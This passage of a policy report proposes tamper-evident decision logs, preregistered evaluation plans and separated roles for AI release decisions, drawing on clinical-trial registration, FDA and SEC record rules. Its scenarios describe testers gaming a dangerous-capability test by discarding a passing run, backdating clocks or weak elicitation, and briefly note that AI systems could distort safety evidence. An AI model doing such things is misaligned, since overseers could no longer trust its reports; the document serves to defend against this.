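| 5. Approval | 22 April, 10:00, chief executive | d09e | Release Heron to business customers, but not to the general public. | The approval relies on the waiver. The biology filter must run on all traffic. The chief executive has read the evaluator's objection. | Entries 3 and 4 |
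| 6. Deployment | 26 April, 08:15, release engineer | d09e | Heron is live for business customers. | The biology filter is running for customers, staff and contractors. | Check that the live model's hash matches the one in entry 5 |

The company tested 7c41 but released d09e. Without the hashes, the log would suggest that the company had fully evaluated the model it released. The waiver gives the reason for the difference and a deadline of 20 May for dealing with it. If the log contains no full evaluation of d09e by then, an auditor can ask why.

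The log also keeps the test result separate from the conclusion. Everyone at the company can agree that Heron completed 171 tasks in run 2 and still disagree about how to interpret the 11 crashes. The plan in entry 1 did not specify how to count crashed tasks, which a more detailed plan, registered in advance, could have done. Without the objection in entry 3, a reader would see two scores below 60% and have little reason to look further.

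### Whether staff would write less candidly

The evaluator in entry 3 might hesitate to put the objection in writing if a lawyer could later read it out in court. The head of safety might prefer to settle the matter by phone. If enough people reacted this way, the log would fill with bland entries and lose its most useful part. Nobody knows how large this effect would be at AI developers. Ojewale and colleagues suggest field experiments on whether the prospect of an audit changes people's behavior.

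A company could reduce the problem by separating deliberation from decisions. The log would contain the decision, the reasons for it and any objection that its author still held at the end. Drafts, tentative worries and arguments in meetings would stay in working papers and minutes, which fewer people can see. Staff could then think aloud and change their minds without every remark becoming a permanent entry. But this offers limited protection in a lawsuit, since a court can order the company to hand over relevant minutes as well as its log. The company can't avoid that risk by not keeping minutes, because auditors need them.

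Another reply is that good records can help a company in court. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough documentation of governance can significantly reduce an operator's liability exposure. It can also make insurance and financing easier to get. The paper contrasts this with Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where the way the industry was run encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts while companies followed formal procedures.

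The nuclear evidence is most reassuring for companies that act on the warnings they write down. If someone used Heron to make a weapon, entry 3 would prove that an employee had raised a concern and entry 5 that the chief executive knew about it. But they would also show that the head of safety had considered the concern and given a reason for rejecting it. Without the entries, the evaluator could still testify, and the company would have to answer from memory, as the witnesses did in the Musk case. Recording objections therefore seems the better choice even for a company worried about lawsuits. A compulsory field for objections would also make it easier to disagree, because filling it in would be routine.

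### Anthropic's plan for centralized records

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026), a public list of targets for improving the company's safety measures, sets a much broader goal. By January 1, 2027, Anthropic wants to move toward an "eyes on everything" state. It would keep comprehensive, centralized records of all its critical AI development activities and use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behavior by insiders, including its own AI systems.

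The goal was still open in the version of the roadmap dated October 19, 2026. The page's update log records several other goals that Anthropic has completed, changed or retired, but it has no entry about this one. Roadmap goals are public targets rather than firm commitments, but Anthropic promises in its policy to discuss any goals it fails to meet in its risk reports.

The policy also makes centralized logs part of the company's plan for AI that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing in November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models. The records have therefore become more urgent.

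Even if Anthropic meets the goal, it may not have a decision record of the kind in the Heron example. The public wording covers development activities but doesn't mention approvals, waivers or the reasons for them. It also doesn't mention protecting the records from alteration. The company could have a complete log of a training run but be unable to show why an executive approved the release. AI systems that help write or analyze safety evidence could also distort it.

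Centralized records are an attractive target for thieves. According to the internal audit paper, records of how controls work in practice can reveal weaknesses and how staff get around the rules, and would be highly damaging if leaked. Raw technical logs may also contain passwords and access keys. Khan and K S found strings that looked like these in 16 of their 45 sessions.

Developers can reduce this risk by keeping sensitive material out of the log. Khan and K S built a prototype that filters out message text and credentials before logging anything. Its log contained none of the credentials and took up a fifth of the space of the raw records. The Heron entries follow the same approach. They contain hashes of the biology test outputs, while the outputs themselves are kept in a more secure place. But a hash can be used to confirm what was in a file only as long as someone keeps the file.

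Developers can also restrict who sees what. The audit paper proposes that general auditors read policies and governance documents, while technical specialists examine model weights and red-teaming logs in a "clean room", a closed computer environment from which they cannot copy anything. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that in October 2026 the company began giving a team from METR, an outside group, access similar to an employee's, because some of the company's safety information is too sensitive to publish. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Ojewale and colleagues add that companies should log who looks at the records and should not use the records as an excuse to monitor their workers.

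Keeping too many records is a problem even if none are stolen. Ojewale and colleagues warn that a system in continuous use can generate millions of records, and the six Heron entries would be hard to find among them. Software can filter and summarize the records, but a simpler solution is to keep decisions in a short, separate log that links to the technical logs. An auditor can then start from the approval in entry 5 and open only the files related to it.

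The links will be useless if the company deletes the files. The audit paper includes a hypothetical finding that a company's standard retention rule erased incident data before anyone could investigate. When someone links a file to a decision, the company should exempt that file from automatic deletion. For Heron, that would mean keeping the outputs of both test runs for as long as anyone might want to question the conclusion in entry 3.

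## Fixing tests and thresholds before the results are known

The Heron plan set the pass mark in advance but not how to count crashed tasks, so the company could choose a counting rule after seeing the result under each one. Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades, and their experience shows which remedies work and where they fail.

### How a failed trial can look successful

A clinical trial may measure many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. Before it starts, the researchers should name a primary outcome, the measure by which they will judge the treatment. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to affect any one outcome. If a trial measures 20 unrelated outcomes, the drug has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of appearing to affect at least one. Real outcomes tend to be correlated, which lowers the figure,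 but researchers who choose the primary outcome after seeing the data can often find one that shows an apparent effect. Changing the primary outcome without saying so is called outcome switching.

AI developers have the opposite incentive to drug companies. A drug company usually hopes to find an effect, while an AI developer hopes to find that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Careless testing can miss a drug's effect or a model's dangerous ability, which hurts the drug company but helps the AI developer.

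Evaluations are also much quicker to repeat than trials. Suppose that Heron has a 60% chance of completing each of the 300 tasks, independently of the others. A single run would fall below the 60% pass mark slightly less than half the time, but the lowest of five runs would fall below it about 96% of the time. A company that logged only its lowest run could nearly always report that Heron was below the threshold.

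### Registration, amendments and locked data

Researchers register a trial by filing a summary of their plan, including the primary outcome, in a public database. *Prevalence of primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that the main US registry opened in February 2000. In 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors began requiring registration as a condition of publication.

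US regulations allow researchers to register a clinical trial up to 21 days after the first participant enrolls, as the National Library of Medicine explains. The journal editors require registration before anyone enrolls, according to Temple University's *Clinical Research* page. A drug trial rarely produces a result in 21 days, but an AI evaluation can finish in an afternoon, so only the stricter rule would work for AI.

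Researchers can update their record on ClinicalTrials.gov at any time, but the site keeps the earlier versions. Since June 2024, readers have been able to view two versions side by side or merged, according to the site's *News and Updates* page. Each record has a "First Submitted" date, so readers can check whether the researchers registered before the trial began.

A trial's full plan is called its protocol. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) contains the current international standard for protocols. Most of the guideline took effect in the EU in July 2025. A protocol should specify the outcomes, the statistical methods, the treatment of missing data and the stopping rules (the conditions for ending the trial early). Researchers may change the protocol through a numbered, dated amendment. They can avoid some amendments by including acceptable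 ranges in the original plan.

Before the final analysis, the sponsor (the organization responsible for the trial) should restrict who can edit the data. In a blinded trial, where some of the people involved don't know which patients received the drug, it should do this before anyone reveals which patients did. Afterwards, the sponsor should change the data or depart from the planned analysis only in exceptional circumstances, and should disclose doing so in the trial report. The guideline also says that the sponsor should not have exclusive control of the data during collection, because it could then make changes that no one could detect. AI developers usually have exclusive control of their own test results.

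The sponsor and the researchers of a clinical trial each keep a trial master file, which holds the records an inspector would need to judge how they ran the trial. It includes the signed protocol and its amendments, the statistical plan, minutes of important meetings, and reports of any departures from the protocol. Some of these records, including the signed protocol, should generally exist before the trial starts. An AI developer could keep a similar file for each release, with the evaluation plan, its amendments, the log of runs and the final conclusion.

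### What COMPare found

Registration makes outcome switching detectable, but researchers still do it. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were publicly listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting standard that allows researchers to change outcomes if they disclose and explain the change. The team compared the published outcomes of each of the 67 trials with those in its pre-trial protocol or, if no such protocol was public, in the registry.

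Fifty-eight trials (87%) had undisclosed discrepancies between their planned and reported outcomes. The published reports correctly presented 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the planned secondary ones. On average, each report also included 5.4 new outcomes without identifying them as new.

The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23.

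| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16, after an average of 150 days |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5, online |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2, online |

Only the *BMJ* formally corrected a trial's outcomes, and only for one trial. The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, and that any interested reader could compare the article with the registration and protocol. That comparison took the COMPare team one to seven hours per trial. Editors at *Annals* said they preferred to check reports against protocols because registry entries were often out of date, but none of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol from before the trial.

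The coding appears reliable. The team published its data sheets, so authors and editors could check them for mistakes, and it knows of two errors among 756 discrepancies. But five prestigious journals may not be typical, and editors may have treated letters from an organized campaign differently from ordinary ones.

The study also cannot show why researchers changed their outcomes or whether the changes made treatments look better, because the team chose not to judge motives or clinical harm. It had no comparison group of unregistered trials, so it cannot show whether registration reduces outcome switching either.

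### Large heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, came closer to measuring the effect of registration. They identified 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

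All of the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had. In 12 of the later trials, the researchers reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If they could have chosen their primary outcome after seeing the results, as many as 14 of the 25 trials (56%) could have reported a success, almost the same share as before 2000.

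This pattern is consistent with registration having stopped outcome switching, but it doesn't prove that it did. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the study cannot separate the effect of registration from other changes around 2000. For example, ordinary heart care improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to show an added benefit. The institute also became more directly involved in running trials. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge both possibilities and do not claim that registration caused the decline. They found that the use of placebos barely changed, so tougher comparison treatments are an unlikely explanation.

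Another weakness is that "registered" in this study means registered before publication, and 18 of the 25 later trials had started before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov did not yet exist. Registration there could not have fixed their outcomes before they began, although it could still have discouraged researchers from switching outcomes at the end. Null results are also common in very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found a significant benefit on the primary outcome in only 33 of 120 such trials.

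### Someone has to compare the plan with the report

A public history of changes is useful only if someone compares it with the final report. In *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023) examined the full registry histories of 1,746 trials at German university medical centers. They also compared the registry entries with the published results for a random sample of 292 of them.

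In that sample, 161 trials (55%) had changed a primary outcome, although many of the changes were minor, such as a more precise description of a measurement. Only two of the 161 publications disclosed the change. In 41 trials (14% of the sample), the latest registry entry matched the publication, so a reader would have had to check older versions to find the change.

Late edits to registered outcomes are a particular concern. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* examined 51 trials with substantive changes to their outcomes. In 31, the researchers most often recorded changes after they finished collecting data on the primary outcome, and in 19 they did so after publishing the results. The researchers may have decided on some of these changes earlier, but the registry can't show that.

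A vague plan is also hard to check. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* found that 74 of 559 published trials had either no registered primary outcome or an unclear one, and that another 92 were registered only after they were complete.

The University of Colorado's medical campus, CU Anschutz, tells its researchers in *Audit History of your Record…Only a Click Away* (2021) that journal editors "routinely check the audit history" of a registry record. The COMPare results suggest that these checks are often inadequate or that editors do not act on them. AI developers should therefore name someone outside the evaluation team to compare each plan with the final report, and publish the differences alongside the results.

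### Registering an AI evaluation

An evaluation plan should settle every choice that could change the conclusion. The table below expands the first Heron entry into a fuller plan. The evaluation lead would sign the plan and add it to the log before the first run.

| What to register | What to decide in advance | Heron's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which model the result applies to, and which changes require a new test | Version 7c41. Any further training requires a full retest. |
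| Task set | The exact tasks, and when testers may replace one | The 300 tasks in the hashed list, with no replacements |
| Effort to draw out abilities | The minimum tools, prompting methods and staff time | Refusals off, step-by-step reasoning on, and at least 40 hours spent improving prompts on practice tasks |
| Scoring rule | Who or what marks the answers, and how to count crashes and disputed answers | Two biologists mark each answer. Testers rerun a crashed task up to three times, then count it as completed if it still crashes. |
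| Threshold | The score that triggers stronger safeguards | 60% or more in either run |
| Stopping rule | The number of runs, and when testers may stop early or add more | Two full runs. Testers may stop early only if Heron has already reached 60%. |

The scoring rule would have affected whether Heron reached 60% in run 2. Its score is below 60% if the testers count the 11 crashed tasks as failures or leave them out (59.2%), but above 60% if they count them as successes. Heron needed to complete only nine of the 11 to reach 60%, and had about an 11% chance of doing so if they were about as hard as the other tasks. That may be a small enough risk to accept, but the company should have decided how to handle it before it knew that the conclusion depended on that decision.

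Counting a persistent crash as a success is deliberately cautious. It gives the testers a reason to fix their software, since the company would benefit from leaving it broken if crashes counted as failures. The minimum effort requirement has a similar purpose, because a developer could otherwise get a reassuring score by not trying very hard.

A plan should also state which kinds of models the test covers. If xAI had registered in advance that its test for lying did not apply to coding models, its later decision to exempt Grok Code Fast 1 would have been more credible.

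Testers should log each run when it starts and when it ends. If they log only finished runs, someone can abandon a run that is going badly and leave no sign of it. With a start entry, the abandoned run appears in the log without a result, and a reviewer can ask what happened. Testers should also log practice runs, marking them as practice before they begin.

The company can still run unplanned analyses, provided it labels them as such. Goldacre and colleagues did this in their own study, identifying two outcomes they had added at the end. In Heron's case, the 50-task recheck of the retrained model was unplanned. Heron scored 54%, but with so few tasks the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so the true rate could still be above 60%. The recheck is still useful evidence, but readers should know that the company chose the size of the test after deciding to retrain the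 model.

The plan should have one authoritative copy. For one trial, the COMPare team found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, two in registries and one in a protocol. Researchers with several versions can follow whichever suits their results. If a developer can't publish its plan because the tasks are dangerous, it can keep the text secret and publish a hash of it to prove later what the plan was.

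### Anthropic's case against prespecified evaluations

Under the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, a model would trigger the threshold for autonomous abilities if it passed at least half of a set of tasks. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced such prespecified evaluations with a requirement for an "affirmative case", an argument based on all the evidence that the model is far enough from the threshold.

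Anthropic's reasons, given in the policy's changelog, were that predefined tests may miss emerging risks, or may be too conservative and trigger safeguards before the real danger point. It also said that its most accurate tests changed too often for advance board approval to be practical. These are serious objections. A developer that followed an outdated plan exactly could release a dangerous model that had passed every test in the plan.

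The *Annals* editors made a similar argument about medical trials in their dispute with COMPare, writing that prespecified outcomes can turn out to be "suboptimal or wrong". CONSORT already permits changes if they are disclosed. An AI developer could likewise add or replace a test at any time through a dated amendment. Requiring the evaluation lead's signature but not a board vote would address the practical objection.

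In a review of its first year under the policy, included on its page of policy updates (2026), Anthropic reported that it had replaced the placeholder tasks in the policy's autonomy evaluation without updating the policy, whose wording was ambiguous about whether an update was necessary. The company believed that the new tasks were a stronger test, and it may well have been right. A short amendment dated before the first run would have let outsiders confirm that Anthropic chose the new tasks before it saw the scores, and it would not have delayed the new test.

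The same review found that some evaluations had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic disclosed this and considered it a low risk that it had seriously underestimated its models. If the plan had required a minimum level of effort, a reviewer could have caught the omission before anyone relied on the scores.

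In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic still says it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. That is a good reason not to fix tests in a policy that may stay in force for a year or more, but a much weaker reason not to register a test the day before running it, when the evaluators must already know what they will do.

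Dated amendments work less well when evaluators have already seen some results. A blinded trial keeps researchers from knowing how each treatment is performing, but AI evaluators can see scores as they arrive and have often tested earlier versions of the same model. An amendment written before the final run may therefore be a response to a worrying score. Each amendment should list the results its authors had already seen.

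Amendments also cannot replace judgement with measurement. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". No pass mark would have settled the question, but a developer in this position can still register the evidence it plans to consider and the findings that would change its mind. If testing then produces one of those findings and the developer decides that the test was too conservative, it can argue this in an amendment, and readers will know that the argument came after the result.

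## Controlling who can write, sign and correct entries

A dated amendment to an evaluation plan proves little if the person who wrote it can also change the date. Drug manufacturers have the same problem with laboratory results. Since 1997, a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule, 21 CFR Part 11, has set out when the agency will accept their electronic records and signatures in place of paper ones.

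### What Part 11 requires

Other FDA rules determine which records a company must keep, and Part 11 applies when the company keeps those records on a computer.

Most of its controls are for closed systems, where the people responsible for the records also control who can use the system. The current text, *Controls for closed systems* in the online federal regulations (eCFR), requires a company to validate its system, which includes checking that it can "discern invalid or altered records". An AI developer could test this by altering a dummy entry and checking whether the system detects the change.

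Only authorized people may use the system, and the company must also check whether each user has the authority to sign or alter a record. Where the order of steps matters, the system should enforce it. For Heron, the log could block an approval until someone had recorded a conclusion about the threshold.

The system must also keep a secure audit trail and automatically add the date and time to it. The company must keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record it describes.

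A correction must not hide the earlier entry. Suppose that Heron's evaluation lead finds a mistake in the test result three days after the head of safety has relied on it:

> On 19 April at 14:25, the evaluation lead changes the run 2 result in entry 2 from 171 completed tasks to 173 because the test software marked two correct answers as wrong.

Both numbers stay visible. The correction looks small, but it means Heron would have reached 60% by completing seven of the 11 crashed tasks, instead of nine. A reader who saw only the new number would not know that the head of safety had judged the risk using the old one.

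FDA's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (Part 11) requires a signed record to show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship. This would help in a dispute like the one over whether OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the safety board, because a lawyer's signature would show whether the lawyer had agreed to the request or only read it.

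Each signature belongs to one person, and the company must link it to its record so that nobody can copy it to another record by ordinary means. A signature that doesn't use biometrics needs at least two components, such as an identification code and a password. The company must also manage signatures so that using someone else's would take at least two people working together.

In an open system, the people responsible for the records do not control who has access, as when an outside evaluator sends test results through another company's file-sharing service. For such systems, Part 11 calls for extra measures as necessary, such as encryption and digital signatures. A digital signature uses cryptography to verify who signed a file and whether anyone has changed it since.

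### Why FDA stopped enforcing part of the rule

In August 2003, FDA announced that it would no longer enforce some of these requirements. FDA's *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003) attributes the decision to concerns that some interpretations of the rule would restrict the use of technology unnecessarily, cost far more than anyone had expected when FDA drafted the rule, and discourage innovation without much benefit to public health.

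The FDA decided to interpret the scope of Part 11 narrowly. It also said it did not intend to act against companies for breaking Part 11's own requirements on validation, audit trails, record retention and copying. Systems in use before the rule took effect in August 1997 received a broader exemption, under certain conditions.

FDA continued to enforce the limits on access, the checks on authority and sequence, the training requirements, the corresponding controls for open systems and the rules on signatures. Companies also still had to follow the other FDA rules that required the records, including any requirement that changes leave earlier entries visible. FDA recommended that each company use a documented risk assessment to decide whether to use audit trails. It noted that audit trails can be particularly appropriate where staff create, modify or delete regulated records in their normal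 work.

Under the guidance, Part 11 generally does not apply when a company prints a record and relies on the paper copy, but FDA may treat the electronic version as the record if staff work from it. An AI developer that files a signed PDF but makes decisions from an editable web page should likewise protect the web page.

FDA intended the 2003 policy to last only while it re-examined Part 11. In 2018 it still described the re-examination as pending, and the closed-system controls had the same wording in June 2026 as in 2003. AI developers can avoid a similar retreat by applying the strictest controls only to the short log of decisions and lighter controls to the millions of technical records behind it.

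### The EU's Annex 11

The EU's closest equivalent is Annex 11 of its guide to good manufacturing practice. The 2011 version was still current in December 2025, according to ProPharma's *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version* (2025). NSF's *Revised EU- PIC/S GMP on Documentation, Computer Systems and AI* (2025) reports that the EU and PIC/S, an international group of drug inspectorates, published a draft revision on 7 July 2025 and took comments until October. They received about 2,900. Paris's *European GMP Regulations* (2026) reported in April that the drafters had sorted the comments but not yet reviewed them in detail, so the final text may differ from the draft.

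PIC/S's draft *Annex 11* is stricter than Part 11 in several ways. The audit trail should show the old and new values, and the system should prompt the user for the reason for the change. The audit trail should always be on. If anyone can switch it off or change the system clock, it should only be an administrator with no role in making or testing the drugs, and doing either should create an entry. Someone not directly involved in the work should review the audit trail, normally before the company releases the batch.

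If someone changes a signed record, the record should clearly appear as unsigned. After the correction of 19 April, Heron's evaluation lead would have to sign the test result again. An AI developer should apply the same rule to any entry that relies on the corrected one. The head of safety would then have to reconsider the threshold conclusion before anyone could approve the release.

### Write-once storage or an audit trail

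The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lets broker-dealers, which are firms that trade securities, choose between two ways of protecting electronic records under Rule 17a-4. From 1997, the rule required them to store these records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as "write once, read many" (WORM). In October 2022, the SEC added the option of an audit trail that can recreate the original record if someone modifies or deletes it. According to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), this audit trail must include every modification and deletion, its date and time and, where applicable, who made it.

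Write-once storage has the advantage of preventing changes instead of just recording them. In the release that adopted the new option, the SEC (2022) acknowledged that its staff did not usually ask for write-once copies, because firms' everyday systems were easier to search. But the staff did ask for them when they suspected that someone had altered a record.

The disadvantage of write-once storage is its cost. Many firms kept a separate write-once system only to comply with the rule. LPL Financial, a broker-dealer, told the SEC that its system was expensive to build and maintain. With an audit trail, a firm can use one system for both its business and its regulator, and an examiner can see how a record changed over time. But an audit trail works only if the software captures every change and nobody switches it off.

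The SEC rejected a looser rule, favored by several trade groups, that would have required only "appropriate systems and controls". It wanted a specific result that it could test, namely whether a firm can produce an altered or deleted record in its original form. Whoever writes the internal-control standards due in January 2027 under the White House accord could use the same test. An auditor can ask a developer to produce the original version of a particular entry rather than rely on its claim that its controls are appropriate.

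The SEC also proposed requiring firms to be able to recreate the versions between the original and the latest, but the final rule requires this only for the original. AI developers should keep every version. If a conclusion changed from "above the threshold" to "uncertain" and then to "below the threshold", an auditor would want to know what happened at each step.

For safety decisions, a developer should use both an audit trail and write-once storage. Using both adds little cost because a decision log is small, with only six entries for Heron's release. The working log can have the audit trail, and the system can copy each entry to write-once storage as soon as someone signs it. Different people should administer the log and the storage, or one person could switch off the audit trail and stop the copies.

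### What FDA inspectors found at two drug companies

The FDA publishes warning letters that describe what its inspectors found. Many concern chromatography, which separates a drug sample into its components to measure the drug's strength and impurities. Each run of a sample through the instrument is called an injection.

In October 2025, FDA inspected Ava Inc., a manufacturer in Willowbrook, Illinois. FDA's *Ava Inc* (2026) reports that staff shared a username and password for the equipment that tested drugs for impurities. Analysts also had administrator privileges, so they could modify and delete data. The inspectors found deleted test sequences in a computer's recycle bin.

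They also compared records that should have matched. The audit trail for one instrument showed no activity from 23 to 30 September 2025, but its daily usage log showed that staff had tested drugs on it during that week. An analyst told them that the system often crashed.

The inspectors then found results from what analysts called "trial injections". In one case, an analyst tested a real product sample and got a result outside the permitted range. After a second trial injection, the analyst repeated the test and got a passing result. The company reported only the passing result and did not investigate the failure. Ava's written procedure required a trial injection and said that its result was for information only and not part of the raw data, so staff who followed the procedure were breaking FDA's rules.

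Ava's procedures also required quality assurance to be separate from quality control, the unit that tests the products. But quality control had been giving the final quality assurance approval since at least 2023. The company said this was probably because of high staff turnover. FDA found the response inadequate and asked for a list of everyone with administrator privileges and an independent review of five years of trial injections.

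The second company was Zhejiang Hisun Pharmaceutical in China. According to FDA's *Zhejiang Hisun Pharmaceutical Co., Ltd* (2015), inspectors who visited in March 2015 found in one instrument's electronic log that someone had disabled its audit trail on 6 February 2014. An analyst then ran 80 injections. The company deleted the results and discarded the supporting data. On 8 February someone switched the audit trail back on, and staff repeated the analyses. The company sent the second set of results to FDA.

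When the inspectors asked how this had happened, the analyst said a former employee had disabled the audit trail. Hisun later suggested that a failed equipment check had invalidated the first results. This may have been true, but the company had deleted the evidence that could have confirmed it.

Hisun had based its decision to release a drug on 44 injections run on another instrument, but the audit trail showed 61. An inspector later found the missing 17 in a backup folder. Hisun said they were for training. FDA replied that a laboratory must keep all its original data, whatever the reason for a test.

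### The same failures in an AI evaluation

The FDA uses the term "testing into compliance" for repeating a test until it gives the desired result. Suppose Heron's testers share one account, which can delete files. They run all 300 tasks as a "warm-up", and Heron completes 61%, which is above the threshold. They then change the prompts and run the tasks again. Heron completes 57%, and they log only this second run.

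The resulting log would look complete. An inspector could discover the first run by comparing the log with a record that the testers did not write, which is how FDA discovered Hisun's missing injections. The scheduling records of the company's computing cluster would show two full runs of the test, and the bill might too. But because the testers shared an account, these records might not show who deleted the first set of results.

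The testers might sincerely believe that the warm-up was invalid, and they could be right if a software fault had inflated the score. FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) allows a company to exclude a result for a documented scientific reason, but the invalid result has to stay in the record, together with the investigation that justified excluding it. The people who decide on the release can then judge the reason for themselves.

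The guidance also restricts the use of real samples in equipment checks. A laboratory should normally use a standard solution, and any real sample it uses should come from a different batch from the one it is testing. AI testers should likewise check their software on separate practice tasks, because a trial run on the real 300 tasks gives them an early look at the result.

Testers can also backdate results. At another Chinese manufacturer, analysts set back the clocks on their instruments and repeated tests, overwriting or deleting the first results. The company then reported only the passing results. FDA's *Qinhuangdao Zizhu Pharmaceutical, Co* (2017) says that inspectors discovered this from audit trail data and that the analysts admitted it when questioned. Heron's testers could do the same on a server whose clock they control, making a second run appear to be the first.

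### Controls for an AI developer

The drug and securities rules suggest the following controls for a log of safety decisions:

1. Give each person an account of their own, and allow shared accounts only for reading. Programs and AI agents that add entries also need their own accounts, each with a named person responsible for it.
2. Have the system add the time and the user's identity to each entry automatically.
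3. Keep the original when someone makes a correction, and show the old value, the new value and the reason.
4. Keep the audit trail on. If someone switches it off or changes the clock, the system should record this and alert a person outside the team.
5. Number every evaluation run in sequence and save its results as they arrive, even if the run crashes or someone stops it. Before a release, compare the run numbers with the records of the computing cluster and explain any gaps.
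6. Make each signature state its meaning. If someone changes a signed entry, cancel the signature and tell everyone whose later decision relied on that entry.
7. Have someone outside the evaluation team review the audit trail before the company approves a release.
8. Check regularly who has access, and remove people who have changed jobs.
9. Test the system by altering a dummy entry and trying to recover the original.

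The numbering in the fifth control comes from a method used for paper records. The FDA suggests that laboratories issue blank forms in numbered sets and account for all of them afterwards, so that nobody can throw away a form with a bad result without anyone noticing.

None of these controls works well if one person can run a test, approve the release and edit the log. FDA recommends that system administrators be independent of the people responsible for the content of the records. An AI developer should separate four roles:

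| Role | What they can do | What they should not be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation team | Register plans, run tests, sign results, add corrections | Approve a release, delete a run, change the log's settings |
| Release approvers | Sign threshold conclusions, waivers and approvals | Change test results, change the log's settings |
| Log administrators | Create and close accounts, maintain the software and backups | Write, sign or correct entries about safety decisions |
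| Reviewer | Read the log, its audit trail and the computing records; sign the review | Change any entry except by adding a comment |

Release approvers may also need to be separate from each other. In the Heron log, the head of safety signed both the threshold conclusion and the waiver. A different executive should have signed the waiver, because the head of safety had an interest in defending the earlier conclusion.

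Separating these roles is harder for a small company, and Ava's explanation shows how easily the separation can lapse when people leave. A developer can prepare by naming a deputy for each role. If one person must temporarily fill two roles, the company should record this as a waiver with an expiry date.

Separation of duties also can't stop people from working together to alter the log. A log administrator and a tester could agree to remove a test run, and a chief executive could order both of them to do so. Detecting this requires evidence that the company doesn't control, such as hashes held by outsiders.

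### How much depends on inspections

None of the three warning letters cites a violation of Part 11. The letter to Ava cites general manufacturing rules that require companies to control access to their computers, keep complete laboratory data and have an effective quality unit. FDA could therefore act in these cases without relying on Part 11's detailed requirements.

The companies also had much of the necessary technology. All of Zizhu's chromatography systems for testing drug ingredients could keep an audit trail, but seven had it turned off. Hisun promised new access restrictions and audit trails, but the FDA replied that activating audit trails and adding passwords would not be enough.

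By law, FDA inspectors can examine "all things" in a drug factory that bear on whether its products break the rules, including records, files and papers. They also read documents that companies never meant as official test records, such as shipping records, if these help reconstruct what happened. An email authorizing the release of a batch counts as an official record.

Inspectors on site can also catch misconduct that a secure electronic log would not reveal, as they did in two cases. At Hisun, an analyst removed a USB drive from a computer that controlled an instrument and, when an inspector asked for it, left the room with it. Managers handed over a drive about 15 minutes later, but the inspectors could not tell whether it was the same one. At another Chinese manufacturer, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory workers, inspectors watched an employee backdate the records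 of seven batches.

Companies also have a strong reason to cooperate with inspections, because FDA may treat a company's drugs as adulterated if it delays or refuses one. FDA put Hisun on an import alert in September 2015, which allowed the agency to refuse Hisun's products at the US border. The agency didn't close the case until June 2017, when FDA's *Zhejiang Hisun Pharmaceutical Co., Ltd* (2017) stated that the company appeared to have fixed the problems.

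But inspectors need a complete record to check reports against. At Hisun, they knew 17 injections were missing because the audit trail showed all 61. Without it, the 44 reported injections might have looked like a complete set. Inspection powers therefore probably account for most of the effect of the drug rules, but the technical requirements make inspections much more productive.

Nobody can use warning letters to measure the two effects separately, because the letters cover only companies that FDA caught, not those that behaved honestly because their systems recorded everything. In 2018, FDA reported that its inspections were increasingly finding data integrity problems, but inspectors may have been looking harder.

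Inspections can also come too late. FDA discovered the repeated tests at Hisun 13 months after they took place, and by then it had already received the results. An AI developer might have replaced a model in that time. Reviewing the audit trail before release is therefore even more important for AI than for drugs.

None of the three state AI laws, including Illinois's with its yearly audit, requires a developer to let officials inspect its evaluation team's computers on site. A developer that adopted every control listed above would still be asking the public to trust that it used them.

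Developers could partly make up for this by voluntarily giving outsiders access. The SEC requires a broker-dealer that keeps electronic records to have either a senior executive or an outside party promise in writing to provide those records to regulators. Before 2022, it had to be an outside party with its own access to the records. An AI developer could similarly let an outside evaluator download the decision log directly and question staff in private. The evaluator would also need the computing cluster's records, because Heron's log would contain only the run that scored 57%.

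## Making later changes detectable with hashes, timestamps and outside witnesses

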